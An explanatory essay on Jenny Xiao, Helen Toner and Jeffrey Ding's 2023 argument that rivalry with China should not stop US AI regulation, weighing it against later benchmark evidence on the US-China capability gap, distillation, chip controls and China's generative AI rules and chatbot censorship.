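# Jenny Xiao's argument that competition with China does not justify avoiding US AI regulation

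## What Xiao, Toner and Ding argued in 2023, and whom they answered

In spring 2023, about six months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, the United States Congress began to consider whether and how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* reported that senators of both parties broadly agreed at a hearing in May that the technology needed rules. They had not settled which ones, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) found no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping legislation like that under way in Europe. A recurring objection was that rules would slow American companies and hand the lead to China. In June, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) replied in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an article in the magazine Foreign Affairs, that China was too far behind, and too constrained at home, for that fear to determine American policy.

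The article is mostly about large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Training one requires an enormous amount of calculation, called training compute, and therefore advanced chips. In October 2022 the US government greatly expanded its export controls, which restrict sales to China of these chips and the tools for making them. The capability gap is the time between the appearance of the best US model and that of a Chinese model with equal measured ability. The race argument is the claim that regulating US AI companies would let China take the lead, so the US should regulate very little or not at all. People who make this argument usually also hold the close-competitor view, that China is near enough for even small American delays to matter.

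Jenny Xiao, a political scientist from Columbia University, had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and co-founded the investment firm Leonis Capital, according to Fortune's *OpenAI Researcher turned VC on what we're missing on the AI Bubble* (2026). Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and was then on OpenAI's board. Jeffrey Ding taught political science at George Washington University. CSET summarised the argument as Toner's in its notice of the article, but the three wrote it together, and it does not distinguish their views apart from one anecdote of Xiao's.

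### The race argument before and after ChatGPT

Technology executives were warning Congress about Chinese competition well before ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him what sort of regulation would not help. According to VentureBeat, Zuckerberg replied that companies should obtain special consent for features such as face recognition, but that Americans had to remain free to innovate in that area, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Toner, Xiao and Ding recall a different warning he gave that year, that breaking up Facebook would strengthen its Chinese rivals.

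Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, applied the same reasoning to AI. He chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which warned in 2021 that the US was not prepared enough for China's progress, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. In an interview that year, he proposed waiting until something bad happened before working out how to regulate AI, because earlier rules would slow everybody down. "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation," he added. Navigating AI Risks' May 2023 newsletter post *Regulate or Compete?* quotes the remark from the news site Protocol. In an undated interview with CEPA, a think tank, Schmidt worried about Europe's draft AI law. As he read it, the law would keep AI out of critical infrastructure unless the system could explain itself, which no existing system could do. In April 2023 he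 also opposed a six-month pause in AI development because "it will simply benefit China", though he wanted immediate talks on guardrails, Fortune (2023) reported.

Toner, Xiao and Ding quote Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a company that supplies the human labour behind AI training data. In May 2023 he called the American position "relatively precarious" and said the country had to "move fastest on the technology". A month later he told an audience of government officials, "We're risking America falling behind," as Bloomberg reported. According to Transformer, Wang told a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee that China was spending three times as much as the US on AI, and that the side that brought new technology into warfare fastest and best would win. Semafor's *The 26-year-old CEO who became Washington's AI whisperer* (2023) reported that he had recently briefed the House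 committee on the Chinese Communist Party twice, and that Scale AI, which held Pentagon contracts, had spent over $1 million on federal lobbying the year before. Wang's remarks present China as a close competitor, but they do not themselves argue that the US should therefore avoid regulating AI.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was asking for regulation when he made the remark that became the best-known instance of the race argument that spring. According to the official record of the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on 16 May, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he suggested licences and tests for models above a threshold of capability and endorsed independent audits. Senator Peter Welch, who wanted a new federal agency for AI and social media, then asked what perils such an agency might bring. Altman answered that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else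 makes faster progress", and that it might place burdens on small startups and open-source projects that only a company like OpenAI could handle. A few minutes later Welch compared AI to nuclear reactors, which require a licence to build, and Altman called the analogy great. Altman thus treated Chinese competition as a reason to design the rules carefully. Toner, Xiao and Ding quote his remark about China without this context, although they later note that AI companies were calling for regulation.

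### Six premises

The authors' reply comes down to six premises, some of which they argue at length and others in a sentence or two.

1. Chinese LLMs trail American ones by years. Chinese researchers who spoke with the authors put the lag at two or three years at least. The article then takes apart two celebrated systems. WuDao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in 2021, had ten times as many parameters (the numbers inside a model that determine how it processes information) as OpenAI's GPT-3. But parameters add little without matching data and compute, WuDao combined the predictions of several models and so inflated its count, and the way researchers posed the test questions flattered some of its results. The search company Baidu launched its Ernie Bot with prerecorded examples only, and users later found that it stumbled over basic arithmetic and translation.

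2. Chinese developers depend on foreign research. They mostly reproduce and adjust work that others publish, like a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream, so that a slowdown abroad would probably slow them too. The authors' most pointed example is a survey paper. More than 100 Stanford researchers wrote a long study of large AI models in August 2021; the Beijing Academy followed seven months later with one of similar length on a related subject, and within weeks a Google researcher found that large sections of it were plagiarised.

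3. They lack chips. China's own industry could make only chips several generations behind the best. In their April 2023 survey of 26 large Chinese models, Ding and Xiao had found 17 that used chips from the American firm Nvidia and three that used Chinese ones. One of the three, Huawei's PanGu-α, appeared to have had much less training compute than good practice would recommend. The authors conceded a gap in the controls: Chinese groups could still legally rent advanced American chips from cloud providers such as Amazon or Microsoft.

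4. Censorship and regulation weigh more heavily on developers in China than in the US. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's LLMs may not even count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. The difficulty behind the joke is technical. Developers have only crude means of keeping a model off a topic, so a company that suppresses every forbidden answer also loses useful ones, and the penalties for a slip push Chinese firms towards caution. China's AI rules of January 2023, and a stricter draft from April, added duties that the authors thought could prove "a real impediment".

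5. American rules need not slow innovation. The authors say this of regulation that is "carefully designed", and remark that US companies were building at an unprecedented pace while asking Washington for guidance.

6. Americans have overestimated rivals before, as when Cold War officials made policy around Soviet bomber and missile "gaps" that did not exist.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Interviews with unnamed researchers and a critique of two disappointing models reasonably support the claim that the publicity around Chinese AI was inflated, but they are weak grounds for estimating the capability gap in years. The claim about American rules rests almost entirely on the industry's wishes, which have since changed. Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 Altman was telling the Senate that the American lead was "not a huge amount of time" and asking for "sensible regulation"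 that "does not slow us down". By then, according to Transformer, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had funded a website opposing a California bill on AI safety testing. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

### What the conclusion depends on

Toner, Xiao and Ding gave two separate arguments that fear of China should not keep the US from regulating AI. The first was that regulation need not slow American firms. The second was that even if it did, China "does not appear poised to surge ahead".

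If well-made rules don't slow American companies, the race argument fails wherever China stands, and it doesn't matter how good Ernie Bot is. If the rules do slow them, the argument fails only if the delay is smaller than the capability gap. Suppose, for illustration, that a set of rules delays American developers by six months. If the gap is 24 months, the low end of what the Chinese researchers estimated, an 18-month lead remains. If the gap is only six months, the lead disappears. Xiao, Toner and Ding gave no estimate of the delay, so in this second case their conclusion depends mostly on the size of the gap.

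China's shortage of chips, its dependence on foreign research and its censorship all bear on whether its lag behind the United States would last. Dependence on foreign research is the most awkward evidence for a lasting gap. Some of any American delay would slow China too, and a country that relies on imitation cannot easily take the lead. But imitation is also an efficient way to stay close behind, so someone could accept everything Xiao, Toner and Ding say about it and still expect a gap of months. The Cold War comparison matters least to the argument, since it shows that Americans can misjudge a rival but not whether they had misjudged China.

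The case for US regulation also depends on a premise unrelated to China, that AI does enough harm to warrant regulation. Without it, the argument shows only that competition with China is no reason to avoid regulating. Xiao, Toner and Ding assert this premise briefly, saying that without regulation the harms of present systems will multiply and the dangers of future ones will go unchecked.

The newsletter Navigating AI Risks had reached much the same conclusion a month earlier, and it set out the two routes more explicitly. Its writers asked first whether regulation was desirable and how it would affect innovation, and second whether the US was on course to keep its lead. They covered the first question more fully than the Foreign Affairs article did. Safety requirements for cars had led to airbags and antilock brakes, often after stiff opposition from manufacturers. A 1974 law that limited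 cardholders' liability for credit card fraud pushed payment networks to detect suspicious purchases with neural networks, one of the technology's earliest commercial uses. On the second question, they gave China more credit than the article did, citing its public spending, large domestic market and enthusiastic citizens, 78% of whom saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, against 35% of Americans. They still judged the US lead large enough to allow guardrails "even if it stifles innovation". Unlike Toner, Xiao and Ding, they also argued that if China came dangerously close, Washington would have quicker ways to protect its lead than leaving its own companies unregulated, such as export controls and limits on investment.

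The agreement between the two pieces gives their argument some support, but they are not wholly independent. The newsletter's writers were probably drawing on Ding's research, since they quote the judgement that China is "far from being a science and technology superpower", and Ding used the same words before the Senate that autumn.

### From the article to the Senate

Toner, Xiao and Ding called on Congress to pass legislation that would make the key tenets of two existing sets of federal guidance enforceable. One was the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding document of October 2022. The other was the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. The three authors argued that if the US risked falling behind in anything, it was in regulation, where China had rules in force and the European Union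 was close to passing its AI Act.

Xiao, Toner and Ding did not settle where new authority should sit, what part outside auditors should play, what companies should have to disclose, or who should be liable when things go wrong. The Senate Judiciary Committee had heard different answers in May. Welch wanted an agency. Senator Josh Hawley doubted that an agency would stay independent of the companies it watched, and preferred lawsuits: "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for rules on particular uses of AI and none on the technology itself. These choices affect the race argument because the delay depends on the kind of regulation. A licence required before release holds up a model in a way that liability for later harm does not.

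On 19 September 2023, Ding made the argument to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Ding's written testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), reproduces two paragraphs on chips from the Foreign Affairs article and repeats its judgement that China trailed by years. It also adds a cause the article had not mentioned, a relative lack of high-quality Chinese text for training. Ding advised senators to "keep calm and avoid overhyping China's AI capabilities", and wrote that claims that American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water" and should not confuse the debate over sensible guardrails.

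Most of Ding's testimony concerned diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy after its invention. Ding thought China was weaker at diffusion than at invention. Ding told the committee that this analysis applied to long-run economic competition and had less bearing on military power, where it might be right to give priority to who invents first. Wang's warnings to the House had been about military power.

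## Model surveys and benchmarks: how far behind China was, and is

If regulation would delay American developers by some months, Toner, Xiao and Ding's argument depends on how many months China is behind. Their most systematic evidence came from a survey two of them published in April 2023, two months before the Foreign Affairs article.

### The 26-model survey

In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (2023), Ding and Xiao studied 26 large AI models that Chinese labs released between 2020 and 2022. They chose the most significant language and multimodal models (which also handle images or sound) by parameter count and training compute, and acknowledged that the list was not exhaustive. For each model, they recorded who built and funded it, its data, size, compute and test results, whether its makers discussed ethics, and who could use it. They also interviewed an unstated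 number of researchers at leading Chinese labs and read discussions of the models on Chinese social media.

Seventeen of the models used Nvidia chips, three used only Chinese ones, and the survey's main table doesn't specify the chips for the other six. This is decent evidence that Chinese labs relied on American hardware, but the count weights very different projects equally. One of the 17 is ConSERT, a small language model that took a few minutes to train on a single Nvidia chip. Another, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, used Huawei chips as well as Nvidia's.

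Huawei's PanGu-α, one of the three all-Chinese cases, best illustrates what a lack of compute can do. Huawei stopped training the 200-billion-parameter model after 40 billion tokens (words and word fragments), so it had five times as many parameters as training tokens. OpenAI had used more than four times as much compute on GPT-3, a slightly smaller model. But chips were not the only constraint. Alibaba had Nvidia's A100 chips for its model PLUG, but trained it for only 35 of the planned 120 days. Two other Chinese models, Inspur's Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, roughly matched GPT-3's training compute in late 2021. Nearly all of the 26 models came out before the export controls of October 2022, so the survey offers little evidence about the effects of those controls.

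### "Not far behind" or "years, not months"

In their April survey, Ding and Xiao judged that the performance of top Chinese models was "not far behind" the best in the West. In a June article with Toner, they relied on what Chinese researchers said and wrote that China trailed by "years, not months". The article mentions the survey's chip count but not its assessment of performance, and they did not explain the change.

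This is partly because the survey relied on weak proxies. Ding and Xiao used parameter counts as a rough guide to performance, and added results from models that had English versions or could be tested through translation. China matched GPT-3 in size after 11 months, with PanGu-α, and in training compute after about 16 months, with Yuan 1.0. In a June 2023 interview, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding said Chinese labs needed one and a half to two years to match GPT-3 on benchmarks. Estimates of the lag therefore range from 11 months to two years, depending on the measure.

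All three figures also use GPT-3, a model from 2020, as the target. The last model in the sample came out on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Ding thought the important step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT was using human feedback to improve the model's answers, and he had seen nothing like it among the 26 models. Neither parameter counts nor the older benchmarks would have reflected that step. The Chinese researchers could take it into account, which is probably the main reason the June estimate was so much more pessimistic.

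Their estimate of "two or three years behind" is ambiguous. It can mean that the best Chinese model matches an American one from two or three years ago, or that China will need two or three years to reach today's American level. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. The second is a forecast. Toner, Xiao and Ding did not specify which gap the researchers meant. Neither the survey nor the conversations placed Chinese and American models on a common scale.

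The research organisation Epoch AI has since built such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On it, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The index may overstate the capabilities of models whose developers train for benchmarks. Even so, a maximum gap of 14 months is hard to reconcile with a lag of two years or more in mid-2023. These later results fit the April verdict better than the June one, even though the evidence for the April verdict was thin.

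### WuDao 2.0, Ernie Bot and the plagiarised review

The Foreign Affairs article supported its estimate with three embarrassments: WuDao 2.0, Ernie Bot's prerecorded launch and the Beijing Academy's plagiarised literature review. English-language reports had called WuDao 2.0, with its 1.75 trillion parameters, the largest language model ever trained. Ding and Xiao found that it was a series of models, including a language model, an image generator and a system for matching images with text. No paper clearly described the full 1.75-trillion-parameter system, so outsiders could hardly assess it.

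The Beijing Academy released the literature review in March 2022. It was about 200 pages long and had nearly 100 co-authors. More than ten of its sections contained plagiarism. Chinese journalists suspected that senior researchers had handed the writing to graduate students and given some of them as little as a week to write a section.

These cases show that the publicity around Chinese AI was a poor guide to its quality, and that Chinese labs were under pressure to respond quickly to each American advance. They can't establish how far behind the best Chinese work was, because the authors picked them as examples of disappointment, and because a rushed literature review is evidence of how a lab was managed more than of how good its models were.

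The survey also included GLM-130B, which was a better guide to China's later progress than WuDao. Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy and the young company Zhipu AI released this English and Chinese language model in August 2022 to users who applied and stated their background and intended use. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The US government's testing body judged it probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download) in the world at the time.

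### DeepSeek R1 and the measurements since

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The release surprised many American observers, as American Affairs recalled. R1 scored 139 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o1-mini, released four months earlier, scored 137, and the full o1, released five weeks earlier, scored 143. R1 was therefore weaker than the best American model but much closer to it than "years" would suggest.

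The US government now runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI (CAISI, 2025). The model was the best from China so far but still behind the American leaders, and CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at that level.

CAISI's most detailed estimate is for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026. CAISI (2026) used item response theory, a method from school exam design, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. A model *i* with ability θᵢ solves a task *j* of difficulty δⱼ with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models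 on 16 benchmarks, weighted five subject areas equally, and drew a trend line through each country's best models. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

DeepSeek's own published results suggested a lag of only about two months. The choice of tests explains most of the difference, as a selection of CAISI's scores makes clear:

| Test | What it measures | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
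|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (non-public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

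Both models score near the top of the mathematics test, so it barely distinguishes them. The wide gaps are on harder tests, two of which use tasks that developers could not simply download and train on. CAISI has an interest in the result, since its parent agency is charged with securing American leadership in AI. But it chose its tests in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its estimate of an eight-month lag deserves more trust than DeepSeek's estimate of two months.

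The next two Chinese releases were closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) placed that model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in hacking and other cyber tasks with a model four months older. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding (building what users see on a web page) and contradicted the common estimate that China was six to 12 months behind. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* cites a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

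Estimates of K3's lag varied by index. The blogger scaling01 found it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives more than half its weight to coding and to agentic tasks, which a model carries out in many steps on its own. A preliminary, unofficial calculation of K3's score on Epoch's index put the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. scaling01 also projected that a Chinese model would not match Mythos Preview until about 11 months after Anthropic launched it in April 2026.

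K3 was much further behind in cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American institutes, tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. In another test, the models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in browser software. The leading models managed to run arbitrary code in about 20 cases, and K3 in none. These results do not measure general ability, but cyber skill is one of the main reasons governments care about the gap.

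Some widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". Business Today (2026) reported the underlying figures, which showed R1 briefly drawing level with the best American model in February 2025 and Anthropic's best model leading by 2.7% in March 2026. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3%.

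A 3% difference in scores may reflect a long delay if models are already close to the top score on the test, or a short one if scores are rising fast. On Epoch's index, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven points correspond to roughly six months. The estimates in months are what matter for the race argument, and the broad estimates for mid-2026 mostly fall between four and eight months.

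Most of these comparisons cover only released models. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview from February 2026, weeks before its launch, and scaling01 suspected that American labs were holding back their strongest systems because of legal uncertainty about releasing them. If so, the gap between the two countries' best models is wider than the gap between their released ones.

An average lead of seven months leaves far less room for delay than the two years assumed in 2023. Rules that delayed American developers by six months would use up most of that lead, unless the delay also slowed their Chinese rivals.

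### Distillation, chips and open weights

If Chinese developers still depend on American work, a US slowdown would slow them too, as Toner, Xiao and Ding argued. In 2023 they were referring to published research, but the dispute is now mostly about distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and official documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. The researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers waiting for other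 people's breakthroughs, a point close to Toner, Xiao and Ding's.

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic told Washington in July that Chinese companies were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, and used this to argue for tighter export controls. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Anthropic has a commercial interest in attributing more of the progress to distillation, and Chinese developers have one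 in attributing less.

Better evidence came in November 2026, when the American companies' countermeasures began to take effect. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but did not. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter, who attributed the delay partly to improved safeguards against distillation. If that anonymous account is right, Z.ai, the leading Chinese developer of open-weight models, could not keep to its schedule without outputs from American models.

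Chips also remain a constraint. American companies control roughly 70% of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese companies about 10%, according to an estimate in a later Foreign Affairs article. Chinese developers have made up part of the difference by using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, a practice similar to the cloud loophole that Toner, Xiao and Ding pointed out in 2023. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large amounts of such computing. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months.

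By contrast, China has a strong position in open-weight models. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release, and Kimi K3 later overtook it in cyber tests. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models from any country had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Chinese models are also often cheap for their ability. DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. Z.ai says that GLM-5.4, which it released three days before the report of the delay, matches models three or four times its size, which developers who merely copied would be unlikely to achieve.

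The second and third premises have therefore held up better than the first. Chinese developers still depend on American chips and, to a disputed extent, on American models, and the events of November suggest that losing either would slow them. Despite that dependence, they have been only months behind for most of the period since 2023. Their dependence is a reason to doubt that China would race ahead if American developers slowed down, but it is weak evidence for a comfortable American lead.

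### What the authors have argued since

Ding has put less weight on the gap between models than on what each country does with them. In his June 2023 interview, he pointed out that about 400 American universities had at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, against about 100 in China. He took this as a sign of how many ordinary engineers each country could train to adapt existing models. He develops the point in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, arguing that limited adoption of earlier digital technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills hold back the spread of AI through the Chinese economy. This argument holds even if the capability gap is narrow, since a country can build a model as good as its rival's and still get less out of it. It is less reassuring about uses that need only a few skilled people and one good model, such as cyberattacks.

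Xiao discussed the prospect of another "DeepSeek moment" in her January 2026 interview with Fortune. She does not appear to have said publicly whether the narrower gap has changed her view of American regulation.

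## AI rules in force: do they slow developers?

Toner, Xiao and Ding expected regulation to burden Chinese developers more than American ones, and thought that carefully designed American rules need not slow anyone. China has since had binding rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) for more than three years. Its experience provides a test of the first claim, but there is less evidence on the second.

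### From the April draft to the Interim Measures

The Chinese rules of January 2023 cover "deep synthesis", a term that the technology company Tencent popularised as a milder name for deepfakes. According to Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, regulators finished the rules five days before the release of ChatGPT and were mainly concerned with faked images and video. Providers had to label synthetic content that might mislead people, register users under their real names, and file details of their algorithms with a government registry. They also had to "dispel rumors" spread with their products. Toner, Xiao and Ding took this to mean that companies would be responsible for any output that contradicted the Communist Party line. That is a plausible reading, but Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, judge that many provisions in these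 rules and in an earlier set on recommendation algorithms were too vague to enforce.

The draft of April 2023 worried the three authors more. It came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and would have made developers guarantee that both their training data and their models' output were true and accurate. An LLM learns from far more text than anyone could check, and Sheehan called the duty a potentially insurmountable hurdle. But the draft lasted only three months. In July, about six weeks after the Foreign Affairs article appeared, the CAC and six other bodies issued the final Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August. Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, compares the two versions in detail. The main changes were these:

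| Matter | April draft | Final Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Take effective steps to improve them |
| Output | Ensure truth and accuracy | Take appropriate measures |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months | No three-month deadline |
| Users who break the rules | Suspend or end their service | A warning or limited features may be enough |
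| Scope | Research and development as well as products | Services offered to the public in China |

The change of scope probably matters most for the capability gap. The measures do not apply to a laboratory that trains and tests a model, or sells it to businesses, as long as it does not offer the model to the Chinese public.

Several groups pressed for the changes. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments. According to Singer and Sheehan, Baidu, which had just released Ernie Bot to a limited group of users, lobbied quietly. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, was the second to sign the final text, after the CAC, a position that indicates influence in the Chinese system. The commission had reason to want growth because youth unemployment had just passed 21%.

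Ding now cites the episode as evidence that Chinese companies can resist their government. In *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, he writes that regulators also dropped a requirement for a blacklist of data sources from the technical standard that accompanies the measures. The standard is still strict. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, write that developers must sample 4,000 items from each body of training data and reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information.

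### How approval works

A company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC before it launches any public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Zhang considers this a licence and wrote in 2024 that no other country required one for generative AI. The CAC cleared 11 companies about two weeks after the measures took effect. By the end of 2023, lawyers were telling Zhang that many firms only had to register their assessments with a local CAC office.

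By 31 October 2026, the number of services that had completed the national filing had grown to 1,245, including 133 in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications, which run on models already filed, had only needed to register locally.

These totals suggest that approval has become routine, but they don't show how long developers wait or how many give up. In January 2024 Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said that only about 40 of the 238 LLMs introduced in China had approval. Some of the others may have been waiting for it, and some may never have needed it because they served only businesses or researchers.

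### Strict on speech, lenient on industry

Zhang cites the Foreign Affairs article as an example of the view that regulation could hold Chinese AI back, and argues nearly the reverse. In Zhang's account, Beijing combines strict control of information with rules that favour industry. The Interim Measures largely repeat existing law, leave difficult questions such as copyright in training data unsettled, and signal to investors and officials that the government wants AI to grow. Zhang found no case up to early 2024 of the authorities using the new AI laws to hold a Chinese AI company liable for an infringement. Courts also helped the industry. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court granted copyright in an image a user had made with an AI generator, which American authorities had generally refused to do.

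Zhang concluded that lenient regulation might give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American firms, which faced lawsuits over copyright and privacy, and European firms, which faced the AI Act. But Zhang also warned that weak oversight could let accidents happen.

Marianne Lu, then a Stanford undergraduate, made a narrower argument in a South China Morning Post opinion article, *Risk of censorship to China’s AI leadership ambitions is overblown*. Lu argued that censorship constrains public chatbots but not industrial systems such as Huawei's model for coal mines, which monitors machinery for faults and does not deal with politics. Employees of Chinese technology companies told Lu that they did not find the rules especially onerous. Lu does not say how many, so this evidence is about as strong as the anonymous interviews behind the Foreign Affairs article.

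The fourth premise combines two claims. The first, that Chinese companies faced heavier AI rules than American ones, is correct, since no American developer needed a government's permission to launch a chatbot. The second is that these rules impeded Chinese companies, and Zhang's evidence suggests they did so much less than the April draft would have.

### What the censorship tests found

Toner, Xiao and Ding also expected censorship itself to make Chinese chatbots less useful. Early in 2024, Nancy Yu tested this for the newsletter ChinaTalk with four Chinese models (Alibaba's Qianwen, Baichuan, DeepSeek and Yi). She asked each model to agree or disagree with seven political statements and to answer four open-ended questions in English and Chinese, on subjects such as China's semiconductor policy and whether the country has the rule of law. For three models, she compared the approved Chinese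 service with a less censored version on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. She could access Yi only on Hugging Face.

All four models criticised Chinese semiconductor policy and made every point that ChatGPT, running GPT-4, had made. Qianwen and Baichuan came close to GPT-4 on non-sensitive questions, especially in English. The models did worse on political questions. Several versions refused to write an imaginary speech by Donald Trump about China. Qianwen answered a question about the rule of law coherently on Hugging Face, but its Chinese service responded with phrases such as "the rule of Frosty".

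Comparing two versions of the same model is a sensible way to look for the effect of censorship, but Yu's test was small and had no scoring system. Some models also reversed their answers when she repeated a question. All the questions concerned politics, law or history, so the test did not measure any effect on mathematics or programming.

Yu's description of how developers censor models helps explain why the damage might stay limited. Developers train a model to prefer approved answers, then add a filter that looks for forbidden words in the user's question or the model's reply and forces the user to start again if it finds any. The filter is separate from the model, so it doesn't affect the model's other abilities.

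In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) ran a much larger test, putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, each in 100 separate conversations. They took the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. Seven models dated from 2023, while DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o represented 2025.

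When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32%, and ChatGLM, an early model with academic origins, 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

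Pan and Xu then checked whether weaker models or different training text, rather than censorship, could explain the difference. Either should also have made the Chinese models do badly on 30 less sensitive questions about Chinese politics, but the gap there was much smaller. Switching to English reduced refusals, but by much less than the difference between Chinese and American models. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only Chinese model in the study that predated the Interim Measures. Pan and Xu caution that none of this proves regulation caused the refusals, since they compared existing models at particular times and could not vary the rules.

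The results support Toner, Xiao and Ding on the narrow point that Chinese chatbots are less useful on politics. The chatbots are occasionally less useful on harmless related subjects too. DeepSeek, for example, refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions there praise Mao Zedong. But DeepSeek's R1 came close to the best American models. A developer can evidently censor a model heavily and still make it good at reasoning, which is what most capability tests measure.

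### Beijing loosens when it feels behind

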